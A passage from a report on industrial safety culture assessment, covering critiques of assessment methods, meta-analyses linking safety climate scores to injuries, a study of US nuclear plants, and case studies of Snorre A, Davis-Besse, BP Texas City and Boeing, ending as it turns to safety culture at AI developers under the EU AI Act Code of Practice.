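Kroll and colleagues are also wary of adding a critic to the team as a remedy. In experiments, appointed devil's advocates had limited effect when their dissent was not genuine. A critic who lacks independence, information, protection or influence may only make the process look more careful.

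They find a better precedent in how large technology companies keep their online services running. Engineers and managers agree in advance on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will tolerate. For example, a target of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days. Once a service exceeds its budget, the team can delay launching new features. Managers can often override the rule, but the engineers deliberately make this difficult and require a review afterwards. An outsider could check this arrangement by counting how often a team exceeded its budget and how many launches went ahead anyway.

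The precedent is limited because outages cost the company money, which gives it its own reason to prevent them. Where safety conflicts with a company's interests, Kroll and colleagues think the commitment has to come from outside, for example through regulation. They choose not to discuss dangers from hypothetical future AI systems, but their point about vetoes still applies there, since a reviewer without authority cannot block either a biased model or a catastrophic one.

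### What defenders can answer

Defenders of assessment can reply that good assessors already look at structure. In 1991 INSAG wanted safety units to report to senior managers and incentives to reward more than output. The IAEA's visit to Borssele led the company to replace its split management. The panel that examined BP used the phrase "safety culture" more than 390 times in about 150 pages, yet it criticised underfunding and held the corporate board responsible, so assessors can evidently use the term without blaming the workers. If the organisation allows it, an assessor could also read the bonus rules and find out what happened the last time a safety manager objected.

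A second reply is that a concept can guide an inquiry without naming a cause that anyone could isolate. Social scientists call such a concept a sensitising concept, and Guldenmund applies the term to safety culture. Silbey quotes the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who saw culture as a context that makes events intelligible and "not a power" that causes them. For example, the bare faces of Schein's manhole workers make sense once someone asks what the workers think a good worker does. Myers, Nyce and Dekker (2016) would widen the inquiry, because they think studying only "safety culture" risks losing the rigour that the concept of culture can offer.

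Anyone who makes this reply gives up the idea of culture as a separate cause, so they can no longer blame an accident on culture or promise that a higher score will prevent the next one.

Guldenmund's criticism is the only one of these aimed mainly at scoring. Assessors who interview people and watch them at work can look for assumptions, and the IAEA designed its self-assessment procedure to do so. Hopkins's criticism applies to any method that examines only beliefs, so it may be a stronger objection to self-assessment than to a peer review in which the reviewer asks who can stop production. Leveson's approach reveals a gap in every method that starts with people and never traces the controls on a particular hazard.

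Silbey's point about power applies to all the methods, because managers usually commission the assessment and decide what to do about it. Anonymity protects people who answer a survey but gives them no say in what follows. The charge of circularity applies whenever someone uses an assessment to declare an organisation safe or to explain an accident, but not to a self-assessment meant only to start a discussion.

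## Whether survey scores and indicators predict accidents

Disasters are too rare for a strict test of whether a poor safety culture leads to them, but researchers have often run a similar test on ordinary workplace injuries. They compare safety climate scores with injury counts and report a correlation, which runs from −1 (better scores always go with fewer injuries) through 0 (no relation) to 1. If the surveys measure anything that affects injuries, the correlation should be negative.

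### What the pooled studies found

Most single studies are small, so the best evidence comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Sharon Clarke published one in 2006, Christian and colleagues in 2009, and Beus, Payne and colleagues in 2010 (*Safety Climate and Injuries*). *Safety climate and safety outcomes* (Jiang, Lavaysse and Probst, 2018) pooled 120 samples with 81,213 people, and 47 of those samples had data on accidents or injuries.

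| Meta-analysis | Whose scores | Which came first | Samples | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clarke | Individuals and groups | Survey | 6 | −0.35 |
| Clarke | Individuals and groups | Injuries | 25 | −0.22 |
| Christian and colleagues | Individuals | Either | 27 (27,639 people) | −0.14 |
| Christian and colleagues | Groups | Either | 13 (421 groups) | −0.39 |
| Beus and colleagues | Groups | Survey | 11 (448 groups) | −0.24 |
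| Beus and colleagues | Groups | Injuries | 10 (251 groups) | −0.29 |
| Beus and colleagues | Individuals | Injuries | 32 (16,011 people) | −0.16 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Individuals | Either | 47 (29,003 people) | −0.14 |

All the correlations are negative, and none is strong. A correlation of −0.24 means that scores account for about 6% of the variation in injuries. If scores and injuries both follow bell curves, a site in the worse half for safety climate has about a 58% chance of being in the worse half for injuries, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The correlations are corrected for the unreliability of questionnaires, so a manager using the raw answers would see slightly weaker ones.

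Survey scores correlate more strongly with injuries across groups than across individuals. One person's score depends partly on temperament, and most people have no injury in a given year, whatever their workplace is like. A department of fifty has more injuries to count, and averaging its scores evens out some of the differences in temperament.

The correlations behind these averages vary widely. For group surveys done before the injuries were recorded, Beus and colleagues estimated that the true correlation could lie anywhere from −0.65 to +0.18, depending on the setting, so in some workplaces a good score may have no predictive value. Questions about managers' commitment to safety predicted injuries best, with a correlation of −0.30 in ten samples covering 431 groups, and this was the only result that held across settings. Even if the answers mostly express a general feeling about management,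 as Guldenmund suspects, they carry some information about injuries.

### Whether climate or injuries come first

Injuries can lower survey scores, so scores and past injuries can be negatively correlated even if safety climate has no effect on injuries. Suppose two warehouses are equally careful, but in March a pallet falls on someone at one of them by bad luck. In June a researcher surveys both and asks for their injury records for the past year. Staff at the warehouse with the injury now think less of their employer's attention to safety, so it has the lower score. The same effect across a hundred warehouses would produce the correlation.

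Most of the research on individuals has this weakness. Beus and colleagues found 32 samples that measured injuries from before the survey and only one, of 49 workers, that measured injuries after it. They argue that the first design tests whether injuries affect climate, and the second whether climate affects injuries. They had enough studies of groups to compare the two designs, but the correlations, −0.24 and −0.29, were too close to show a difference. Climate and injuries probably affect each other. Payne (2010), in *Leading and lagging*, makes the same argument about chemical plants, where climate should be both a leading and a lagging indicator of incidents such as leaks.

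The meta-analyses disagree about whether the correlation is stronger or weaker when the survey comes before the accidents. Clarke found that it was stronger, while Jiang and colleagues found that it was weaker by about 0.13 after they allowed for the type of questionnaire and the riskiness of the industry. Their average correlation was only −0.14, so an individual's score may be a very poor guide to that person's later accidents. Clarke may have found a stronger correlation because she combined studies of individuals with studies of groups. If her survey-first studies were mostly of groups, their correlations would have been stronger regardless of the order.

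Surveying staff before counting injuries does not fully solve the problem either, because some workplaces have high injury rates year after year for reasons such as old machinery. Suppose the correlation between one year's injuries and the next is 0.6, and past injuries lower staff's ratings of their employer enough to produce the correlation of −0.29 that Beus and colleagues found. Scores would then correlate at about −0.17 with next year's injuries (0.6 × −0.29) even if climate had no effect on them. That is most of the −0.24 correlation found in survey-first studies. A convincing study would need to show that scores improve on a forecast based on past injuries alone.

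Survey scores also become less predictive over time. In the studies that surveyed groups first and counted injuries afterwards, correlations were weaker when the counting period was longer. Safety+Health's *Safety assessments should be conducted at least every 3 months, study says* describes research by Mindy Bergman and colleagues, who followed 42 chemical manufacturing sites in a dozen countries for four years. Survey results predicted incidents best in the first month and less well in the second and third. From the fourth month on, they had "basically no predictive power", according to Bergman. On this evidence, an annual survey would be useless for predicting incidents during most of the year.

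### The study of American nuclear plants

Injuries are a poor guide to reactor safety, and an earlier review for the NRC found less evidence on safety culture and operational safety at nuclear plants than at chemical plants. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) tried to fill this gap in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*. Two of them worked for the NRC and one for INPO, which owned the survey data.

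The survey ran from June to August 2010 and covered 63 sites, or 97% of those operating in the United States. The researchers invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each site, 6,333 in all, and 2,876 gave usable answers, an average of 46 per site. The researchers began with 110 statements and kept 60, on nine topics. They then compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and again in 2011. With 63 sites, correlations of −0.26 or stronger were statistically significant.

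| Performance measure | 2010 | 2011 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Concerns that staff took to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36 |
| Inspection findings with a cause related to culture | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| Those due to human performance | −0.28 | −0.12 |
| Those due to poor handling of known problems | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Recurring themes in findings that the NRC thought the site was not tackling | −0.23 | −0.26 |
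| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31 |
| Staff accident rate | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Higher numbers are worse on every measure, so a negative correlation means that sites with better scores performed better. Six of the 11 correlations were significant in the first year and seven in the second. Chance alone would produce about one significant correlation among the 22. However, the measures overlap, because two rows in the table are subsets of the row above them.

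Morrow and colleagues describe the same-year results, for 2010, as stronger and more consistent than those for 2011. But the average correlations for the overall score are nearly identical, at −0.26 in 2010 and −0.27 in 2011. The 2010 figures cover the whole calendar year, so some of the events happened before anyone answered the survey and could have influenced the answers.

Some of these measures depend on people's opinions. NRC inspectors decide whether a finding has a cultural cause, and staff usually know when the NRC is watching their plant more closely. Shutdowns, chemical impurities and lost output are better evidence because they depend much less on anyone's view of the plant, and all three correlated significantly with the score in 2011.

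Results for single topics were less stable. Scores for the quality of training had a correlation of −0.46 with shutdowns in 2010 but only −0.09 in 2011. Scores for a questioning attitude were more consistent, with correlations of −0.41 and −0.48 with concerns taken to the NRC. Personal responsibility for safety had little connection with most measures, probably because nearly everyone claimed it (the average score was 6.54 out of 7).

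The researchers also used all nine topics together to predict each measure. The topics accounted for 48% of the variation in the next year's concerns, but with only 63 sites, nine columns of random numbers would account for about 15%. The usual adjustment for this lowers the 48% to 39%, and lowers the figure for the next year's shutdowns from 20% to 6%.

The staff accident rate was the only measure that did not correlate significantly with the overall score in either year. It is also the measure closest to what the meta-analyses counted. A plant's injury record is evidently different from the condition of its reactor systems, so a result about one may not apply to the other.

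Another weakness is that Morrow and colleagues used indicators as a substitute for reactor accidents, which are too rare to correlate with survey scores. These indicators may not predict accidents well, and the earlier NRC review concluded that the field still needed to identify reliable ones. If a survey correlates with an indicator at −0.27, and the indicator correlates with accidents at 0.3, the survey's correlation with accidents through that indicator is only about −0.08. Morrow and colleagues also caution that a single survey cannot establish cause, and that nobody has set a score below which a culture is unhealthy.

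### What could distort these results

Climate scores may correlate with outcomes partly because the same person often reports both. Someone who dislikes the company may give it low marks and also remember more injuries. In the studies of individuals that Christian and colleagues pooled, 92% of the outcome measures were self-reports. But self-reporting does not seem to explain the link with accidents. For groups, the correlation between climate and accidents was −0.42 when accidents were taken from medical or official records and −0.21 when they were self-reported, although only two samples used self-reports.

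The worry is more serious for behaviour. Jiang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between safety climate and safe behaviour in 86 samples with 53,647 people, which is much stronger than any result for accidents. But if most of these people rated their own behaviour, as in the earlier meta-analysis, part of the correlation may come from people who describe everything favourably, including themselves. That would make it weaker evidence for Zohar's view that perceptions guide conduct.

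Under-reporting probably has the opposite effect, weakening the measured correlation between safety climate and injuries. Beus and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both cite a US government audit suggesting that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported. Suppose a site with a good climate has 20 injuries and staff report 18. A site with a bad climate has 30, but staff report only 15 because they fear discipline. The second site then looks safer in the official record. The true link between climate and injuries may therefore be stronger than the published one.

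Journals may also prefer studies that find a link, which would make the published correlations too strong. Beus and colleagues, and Jiang and colleagues, looked for unpublished work by searching conference programmes, posting requests on mailing lists and writing to researchers. This helps, but it would probably miss most studies that found no link and were never written up.

Some questionnaires inflate the correlation between safety climate scores and injuries by asking how dangerous the job is. Roofers fall more often than accountants, whatever their employers think about safety, so answers about danger will correlate with injuries regardless of the safety climate. Half of the questionnaires that Beus and colleagues judged to contain irrelevant material had such questions.

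The hardest problem is that researchers have to use minor injuries as a proxy for catastrophes. Beus and colleagues tried to separate studies that counted only the more serious injuries, which US employers must record, from studies that also counted minor ones. When groups were surveyed before the injuries occurred, the uncorrected correlation between survey scores and injuries was −0.08 in studies of the more serious injuries and −0.24 in studies that included minor ones. The first figure comes from only two studies covering 50 groups, too few to show a real difference. Even the more serious injuries are mostly far less severe than a catastrophe, and BP's injury figures were improving before the explosion at Texas City.

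### What a low score can be used for

Suppose a regulator oversees 100 sites, and five of them have a dangerous culture. Its test flags 80% of the dangerous sites and 20% of the rest.

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 4 | 19 | 23 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 76 | 77 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The test flags 23 sites, of which only four are dangerous. If the regulator fined all 23, it would wrongly fine 19. It would also be a mistake to tell the other 77 that they had passed, because one of them is dangerous and its managers could use the result to dismiss complaints.

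The result is still useful for deciding which sites to review next. A flagged site has a 17% chance of being dangerous, compared with 5% for a site picked at random and about 1% for an unflagged site. If the regulator sent experienced reviewers to the 23 flagged sites instead of all 100, they would reach four of the five dangerous ones. The regulator should also have them visit a few unflagged sites at random, partly to check whether the test works.

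A second test can narrow the list. If the reviewers are as accurate as the first test and their mistakes are unrelated to its mistakes, they will flag about seven of the 23 sites, and about three of those will be dangerous. But they will also clear roughly one of the four dangerous sites. If both tests rely on what staff are willing to say, their mistakes will be related, and the second test will add less.

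An 80% detection rate also overstates how well surveys work. If scores and danger both follow bell curves and have a correlation of −0.24, the 23 lowest-scoring sites will include about two of the five most dangerous, compared with an average of one for 23 sites picked at random. A survey this accurate is a reasonable way to decide which sites to visit first, as long as the others can still be visited.

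### Whether acting on an assessment makes a workplace safer

A survey that predicts accidents poorly could still be worthwhile if it prompted managers to fix something. There is much less research on whether surveys help in this way than on whether their scores correlate with accidents. Zohar's experiment with supervisors, in which audit scores improved after feedback, is some of the best evidence that acting on workers' perceptions helps, but better audit scores don't necessarily mean fewer accidents, and the follow-up was short.

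A higher survey score after a safety programme does not prove that people work more safely. Cooper and Phillips (2004), in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship*, surveyed employees at the start of a programme to improve safe behaviour and again a year later, and found that changes in climate scores did not necessarily match changes in behaviour. A company that repeats its survey to check whether a programme worked should therefore also observe people at work.

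There is much more research on training. Bisbey, Linhardt and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Training Contribute to Workplace Safety?*, gathered 666 results from 157 studies. But training is only one possible response to an assessment, and often the wrong one. In the invented night shift example, the workers already knew how to use the fault form. Evidence that training works does not show that an assessment helps managers choose the right remedy.

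Evidence from a single organisation is hard to interpret because there is nothing to compare it with. At Borssele, workers exceeded the daily radiation limit much less often after the IAEA's visit, but nobody knows what would have happened without it. Organisations also tend to seek help after an unusually bad year, and the next year is usually better whatever they do. If the correlation between one year's accident rate and the next is 0.5, a site whose rate is 20 above the average will on average be only 10 above it the following year. A consultant hired between the two years could appear to have halved the gap without having had any effect.

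A randomized trial would avoid both problems. A company with 100 sites could assess 50 of them, chosen at random, and act on the results there first. If this halved the accident rate, researchers would need about 68 accidents across all the sites to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If each unassessed site had two minor injuries a year, they would have enough within six months. They would need about 90 years for a type of disaster that happened on average once a century at each unassessed site.

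Trials can therefore test whether acting on assessments reduces minor injuries, equipment faults or unplanned shutdowns, but not whether it prevents disasters. The argument that it prevents disasters has to rely on how assessments are supposed to change organisations, which is also poorly understood. A literature review for the NRC on evaluating attempts to improve safety culture calls for more attention to how organisations create, maintain and strengthen their cultures. It is not even established that a better safety climate improves safety performance. *Enhancing hospital safety*, a recent study of hospital staff, found a strong link between the two, but called for further research to establish whether climate is the cause.

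## Why assessments have missed problems before major accidents

A safety culture assessment can miss a danger because its questions are poor. Even a well-designed assessment can miss it if staff who know about the danger keep quiet or tell someone who has no power to remove it, or if managers don't want to know. Investigators later examined an oil platform, a nuclear plant, a refinery and an aircraft manufacturer that others had already checked, and their findings suggest some of what the earlier assessors missed and why.

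### Snorre A

In 2003, the year Statoil took over the field, researchers surveyed safety culture on Snorre A, an oil and gas platform in the Norwegian North Sea. Antonsen, in *Assessing Safety Culture*, compared the results with two investigations of a gas blowout there in November 2004 to find out whether the survey had predictive value. Staff had described a much healthier culture than the investigators did.

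The crew had been pulling pipe out of a damaged well so that Statoil could reuse the well. The pipe acted like a piston and sucked up gas, which escaped through the seabed and made the sea under the platform bubble. Lindberg's *Blowout on Snorre A* reports that the regulator thought only chance and favourable circumstances had prevented a major accident. The regulator listed 28 breaches of the regulations, including poor risk assessment and too little involvement by managers. Statoil's *Snorre A blowout causes analysed* (2005) describes a later study with university researchers that found "professional objections and critical questions have not been sufficiently welcomed".

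Part of the explanation is that Statoil committed 21 of the 28 breaches on land, while planning the job, and only seven on the platform. People offshore know whether their supervisor listens to them, but few would know how carefully an office on land had assessed the risks of a particular well.

The culture could also have worsened after the survey. Statoil's study found that reorganisation after the takeover had left people unsure who was responsible for what. But the earliest breach occurred more than a year before the blowout, so not all of the problems were new.

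The staff may also have been right to think well of themselves. World Oil (2008) credits the crew's imagination with saving the platform. About 35 people stayed aboard, broke several safety rules to restore power, and pumped heavy mud into the well until the gas stopped. A survey could have recorded their competence accurately and still missed the danger in a plan made by someone else.

### Davis-Besse

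Before 2002, Davis-Besse's good official record was based mainly on routine inspections and performance indicators. *Safety Culture in the Nuclear Power Industry* (Alexander, 2004) explains that the NRC assumed a poor safety culture would become evident during ordinary inspections. INPO's peer reviewers also looked for symptoms of a poor safety culture.

In March 2002, workers found corrosion in the reactor's lid, caused by boric acid in the cooling water. The NRC's investigators concluded that the plant had not followed up properly on experience elsewhere. An independent review blamed managers for paying too little attention to nuclear safety.

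Engineers and regulators knew that boric acid had corroded a reactor vessel at Turkey Point, in Florida, in 1987. After another plant found cracks in the nozzles that pass through its reactor's lid, the most vulnerable plants came under pressure to shut down for inspection. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, asked to wait until the plant's next scheduled shutdown. NIRS, which campaigns against nuclear power, has published a photograph of extensive corrosion on Davis-Besse's reactor lid. It says that FirstEnergy and the NRC both had the photograph before the reactor's previous restart.

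If so, they had the information but were not alarmed by it. People soon stop seeing a stain as a warning when it has done no obvious harm, and an inspector who finds nobody on site worried about it has less reason to worry. Indicators don't protect against this, because someone has to recognise a fault before anyone can count it. Davis-Besse's record was good partly because people had not recognised the corrosion for what it was, and that record gave the NRC no reason to look harder.

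INPO also found fault with its own reviews. Alexander reports that it decided it needed to recognise weak attention to safety more readily, discuss it more openly and get better at finding its organisational causes. The need for more open discussion suggests that reviewers' tact may have been part of the problem.

### Texas City

Assessors correctly identified serious problems at BP's Texas City refinery before the accident there. In 2003, BP's auditors described the condition of the refinery's equipment as "poor". Late in 2004, the head of the refinery asked for the "brutal facts" about its culture, and consultants from the Telos Group surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) quotes the consultants' January 2005 findings: "There is an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents at Texas City."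 Workers thought managers focused too much on matters such as seat belts and not enough on the risk of explosions.

In July 2004, by contrast, the refinery's managers had shown a senior BP executive a "best ever" injury rate. The explosion happened on 23 March 2005, two months after Telos reported.

The Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents for the US government, concluded that people at the refinery did not report or learn from warnings. The explosion happened after a tower was overfilled during start-up. In more than three-quarters of start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid in that tower had risen beyond the range of its gauge. Operators had not reported this, and managers had not looked at the computer records. BP had investigated only two of eight earlier releases from the unit's vent system as safety incidents.

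The refinery's managers presented Telos's findings to BP's executives in February 2005. The executives considered intervening further but did not, because injury rates had improved. The federal workplace safety agency also relied on injury rates. EHS Today's *CSB* (2007) reports that the Chemical Safety Board criticized the agency for concentrating its inspections on sites with high rates.

Budget cuts were also an obstacle. The head of the refinery accepted the Telos findings in full but could not pay for the changes they implied. BP's refining executives had ordered a 25% budget cut for 2005, and the refinery head recovered less than half of it. Telos had noticed that managers could put off spending on old equipment without risk to themselves, since the consequences might come "on someone else's watch".

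#### The Baker panel

At the Chemical Safety Board's urging, BP then set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker panel after its chairman, former US secretary of state James Baker. Its report concludes that BP had improved personal safety and mistaken this for evidence of good process safety.

The panel found no suitable existing questionnaire on process safety, so it wrote its own, with 65 statements. In May 2006, 7,451 of the 10,298 employees and contractors at BP's five US refineries completed it. In an ordinary staff survey, 60% favourable answers might count as good, but because this one concerned catastrophic accidents, the panel thought managers should pay attention once about 20% were unfavourable.

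It reported results for each refinery separately, whereas BP's own reporting system combined the figures for different sites before they reached the head of refining and marketing. At the end of 2004, Texas City had completed only 33% of the actions from its process safety investigations. If the other four refineries had each completed 95%, an executive who saw only the average would have seen 83%.

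The panel's figures on overtime also suggest how people get used to a risk.

| Refinery | Operators' overtime, as a share of standard hours | Hourly workers who said loyalty to their unit put them under pressure to work overtime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cherry Point | 17% | 72% |
| Toledo | 20% | 61% |
| Carson | 24% | 53% |
| Texas City | 27% | 56% |
| Whiting | 28% | 48% |

Workers at the refineries with the most overtime were generally the least likely to report this pressure. Five refineries are too few to prove much, and the panel notes that many workers like overtime. But long hours may stop feeling like pressure once everyone works them. The panel also found Cherry Point the most open and trusting refinery, so its workers may have answered more frankly. An assessor who ranked the refineries by these answers would have rated the one with the least overtime worst.

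### Boeing

Boeing described safety as one of its foundations, and its chief executive, Dave Calhoun, urged "all teammates to use their voices to speak up". After the two 737 Max crashes, Congress ordered an outside review of the company's safety culture. The FAA convened a panel that included its own officials and representatives of airlines, unions and other aerospace companies. NTD's *FAA Expert Panel Finds Boeing Safety Culture Inadequate and Confusing* reports that the panel drew on more than 250 interviews and meetings, seven surveys and over 4,000 pages of documents.

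In February 2024 the panel reported that it had found no "objective evidence" of a commitment to safety that matched Boeing's description. It identified 27 areas where the company's procedures or culture fell short. Koenig (2024) highlights the panel's findings that there was a "disconnect" between senior managers and everyone else, and that employees who check Boeing's aircraft doubted whether they could raise problems without retaliation.

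These doubts matter more at Boeing than they would at most companies, because the FAA lets some Boeing employees do certification work on its behalf while Boeing pays them. The company had reorganised their management to protect them from interference, but the panel thought retaliation was still possible through salaries and the ranking that decides who is furloughed first, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024).

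Retaliation of this kind is hard to detect. An engineer who holds up a delivery in March and gets a small pay rise in December cannot easily prove a connection, and a manager can sincerely deny one. Colleagues may still conclude that the two are connected. Senior managers could therefore find no proven cases of retaliation and believe that everyone felt free to speak, while the people doing the inspections believed the opposite.

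### Who chooses the assessors

Assessors can be frank about an organisation's problems even when it chooses or pays them, so the cases do not justify a rule that assessors should never work for the organisation they assess. The head of the Texas City refinery chose Telos, which gave a blunt assessment. BP formed and paid for the Baker panel, which found serious weaknesses at all five refineries. *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board* describes the panel's work as "thorough, independent, and credible".

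Management influenced what the panel could learn, however. BP's lawyers sat in when the panel's technical consultants interviewed the refinery managers and their direct reports. The company also withheld documents about individuals, including performance contracts and disciplinary records. Outsiders most need candid answers from a manager's direct reports, who are unlikely to criticise the manager in front of the company's lawyer.

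Who investigates an accident can also affect what the investigation concludes. According to EHS Today's *BP* (2005), BP's own inquiry into Texas City stressed that staff had failed to follow procedures, whereas the Chemical Safety Board put much more weight on budgets, bonuses and the conduct of executives. Statoil's first response to the Snorre blowout was to ensure that people there followed its work processes and management systems, according to its *Taking action after Snorre inquiry* (2005). Ten months later, its study with outside researchers added the unwelcome objections.

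Congress specified by law what kinds of people should serve on the panel that reviewed Boeing, so the company could not pick its own reviewers. The FAA's role was more awkward, because the panel was partly examining a system of delegation that the FAA supervised. The panel still addressed seven of its 53 recommendations to the FAA alone and two to the FAA and Boeing together.

### Allowing for hindsight

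An investigator who knows that a well blew out will read its planning documents very carefully. If the regulator had studied an untroubled platform just as closely, it would probably have found breaches there too, and nobody knows whether 28 is an unusually high number. Statoil later reviewed other parts of its organisation and reported no similar weaknesses. Snorre may have been exceptional, or a company checking itself may be less thorough than a regulator after a blowout.

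Some warnings were easier to make than they seem in hindsight. A safety plan at Texas City, dated eight days before the explosion, said that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". But 23 workers had died there in the previous 30 years. If those deaths had occurred one at a time and at random, the chance of at least one more would have been 54% over 12 months and 68% over 18. The chance was lower because some people died together, but anyone who knew the site's history could have made a similar prediction, and that history should have caused alarm even without a survey.

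The Telos findings are more credible because the consultants wrote them before the explosion and could compare the refinery with others they had visited. They said they had never seen such "intensity of worry" among the people closest to the equipment. Even so, the explosion came only two months later, which is a short time to change a culture. It is fairer to criticize managers for going ahead with the fatal start-up when they knew that three instruments and safety devices on the tower were faulty and had not been repaired.

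### Two problems that assessors caught

In March 2006 the Baker panel's technical consultants visited the Whiting refinery in Indiana and checked its rupture disks. A rupture disk is a thin sheet, here mounted under a relief valve, that should burst if the pressure in a vessel gets too high. It responds to the difference in pressure between its two sides, so if pressure builds up in the space between the disk and the valve, the disk will burst too late. The consultants found pressure in that space on one tower, where operators had been recording it at seven of the eight disks every quarter for at least two years.

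BP quickly corrected the fault and warned its other refineries. Staff had repeatedly measured and recorded the problem, but nobody had acted on the readings. The consultants found it by checking a particular safeguard instead of asking about attitudes, much as Leveson, a member of the panel, would recommend.

The Davis-Besse reactor stayed shut for two years after the corrosion was discovered, and the NRC would not approve a restart until it was satisfied with the plant's safety culture. Consultants led by Sonja Haber independently evaluated that culture in February 2003, using interviews, observation and a survey. According to NRC (2003), they concluded that FirstEnergy had taken steps to improve it.

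In November 2003, however, several important departments answered some questions in the company's own survey more negatively than they had in March. In a letter to the company, NRC (2004) said it could not close the safety culture item on its restart checklist until it understood why. Its inspectors found that managers had not dealt properly with complaints about working hours, had handled some reorganisations badly, and had not always foreseen how staff would take their remarks. The inspectors then recommended closing the item.

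The staff were strikingly candid, given that their jobs depended on the restart and flattering answers would have helped bring it about. They may have seen the survey as their best chance to complain about the hours. The survey showed that they had lost confidence in management, but nobody can show that dealing with this prevented an accident. The NRC also looked beyond safety culture. Its restart order, *EA-03-214*, required independent assessments of operations, engineering and safety culture every year for five years, and an inspection of key parts of the cooling system partway through the next operating cycle.

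### Whether the results should have consequences

People who want assessments to carry penalties or rewards can cite Davis-Besse and Texas City. Managers at Davis-Besse could not restart the reactor until they had explained the bad survey answers, while executives at Texas City heard about much worse answers and did not have to act on them.

The severity of the consequences also matters. After the Snorre blowout, prosecutors fined Statoil 80 million kroner, then the largest corporate fine in Norwegian history. A newspaper calculated that the fine equalled about one day of the company's after-tax profit. The platform's 74-day closure delayed about 4 billion kroner of revenue for its owners, 50 times the fine. Withholding permission to operate is therefore likely to get more attention than a fine, though a regulator can do it only rarely.

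Opponents reply that people will protect themselves by giving the answers that earn rewards. Alexander's example is a regulator that compares the number of maintenance problems a plant finds for itself with the number inspectors find. Managers can improve the ratio by having workers report trivial faults. She also reports the argument that regulators' assessments may discourage companies from assessing themselves.

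Evidence from Texas City supports both sides. Until 2003, the refinery's bonus formula included a measure of whether managers had completed process safety actions on time. After BP removed it, the share completed fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the manager responsible for process safety linked the fall to the change. Yet after a fire in 2004, BP's investigators wrote that incentives at the refinery "may encourage hiding mistakes", and the 2005 safety plan said staff were not reporting some incidents because they feared the consequences.

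These findings are compatible because managers have to do the work to complete a repair, whereas they can lower the number of reported mistakes by discouraging reports. It therefore seems safer to penalise an organisation for leaving a known problem unfixed than for getting a poor score. The NRC came close to this at Davis-Besse when it asked for an explanation of the worse answers. The FAA has also accepted all 53 of the Boeing panel's recommendations and, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), is tracking the completion of each.

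Organisations can also manipulate their records of completed actions. The Baker panel found that BP's auditors kept reporting the same faults at its refineries, which suggests that people had often treated symptoms rather than causes. *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* (Rolfsen, 2017) describes how Norway's rail administration put a great deal of effort into responding to an assessment in 2010, but a follow-up a year later suggested that its remedies suffered from the same organisational weaknesses they were meant to correct. Someone who checks only whether the actions were completed would miss this.

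### Confidentiality or disclosure

The best argument for confidentiality is that some assessments would not happen without it. A refinery manager who expected the results to be published would probably not ask consultants for the "brutal facts". Companies also involve lawyers when findings will be published, because anything an employee admits may help someone who is suing the company. The Baker panel tried to limit this by stating that it had not written its findings for use in court, but BP's lawyers still attended the interviews with senior refinery staff.

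Confidentiality harms people who face the danger but have no say in the response. The Telos report was alarming, but it stayed within BP. If it had been public, the refinery's workers, its neighbours and the federal inspectors could all have asked what BP planned to do about it. Electricity Forum's *Ohio Nuclear Plant Can Reopen, Agency Says* reports that an outside expert named Blanch asked for the plan to reform Davis-Besse's safety culture but did not get a copy until the NRC had announced its decision to allow the plant to restart. Any flaw he found would have come too late to affect that decision.

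Assessors can publish their findings without exposing the people who spoke to them. The Baker panel's report names each refinery and prints the full questionnaire, but the panel promised not to report results for any group of fewer than 15 people. The title of Bezilla (2005), *Resubmittal of Redacted Organizational Safety Culture and Safety Conscious Work Environment*, indicates that FirstEnergy sent the NRC a redacted version of a later assessment of Davis-Besse. Unless somebody outside the company can check the redactions, readers can't tell whether they only protect staff or also hide embarrassing findings.

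This compromise does not help when a manager would rather have no assessment than a public one. A regulator could require assessments, as the NRC did at Davis-Besse, and still let companies commission private ones. The private assessments would be more useful if companies had to tell the regulator about any serious physical hazard found during them. The Baker panel's consultants did something similar within the company when they told Whiting's managers about the rupture disks without waiting for the final report.

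Publishing the panel's report seems to have had limited effect on other companies. *The impact of the BP baker report* describes a survey of 384 subscribers to a process safety mailing list, two years after the panel reported. They knew the report and thought its findings applied beyond BP, but said that few organisations had used the panel's questionnaire, which anyone could copy. The panel said in 2007 that BP had not established an open and trusting environment at its refinery in Toledo, Ohio. The refinery later had a fatal fire, but the panel's finding does not show that poor communication caused it.

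## What has been assessed at AI developers so far

Much of the public evidence about safety culture at AI developers comes from company documents and from experts who have read them. The evidence includes a European rule on what a healthy safety culture should look like, two sets of ratings, a staff survey and statements by insiders. None of these is a full safety culture assessment like the IAEA's at Borssele, where assessors surveyed and interviewed staff, held focus groups and watched people at work.

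### The European measure on risk culture

Under the European Union's AI Act, companies must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that companies can follow to show that they comply. The Commission says the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* is relevant only to a small number of companies. In a statement in the chapter, the experts who led the drafting assumed there would be between 5 and 15.

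Measure 8.3 of the Code calls on those companies to promote a "healthy risk culture". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, summarises the measure as seven signs in its *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The right-hand column suggests what an assessor would need to see.
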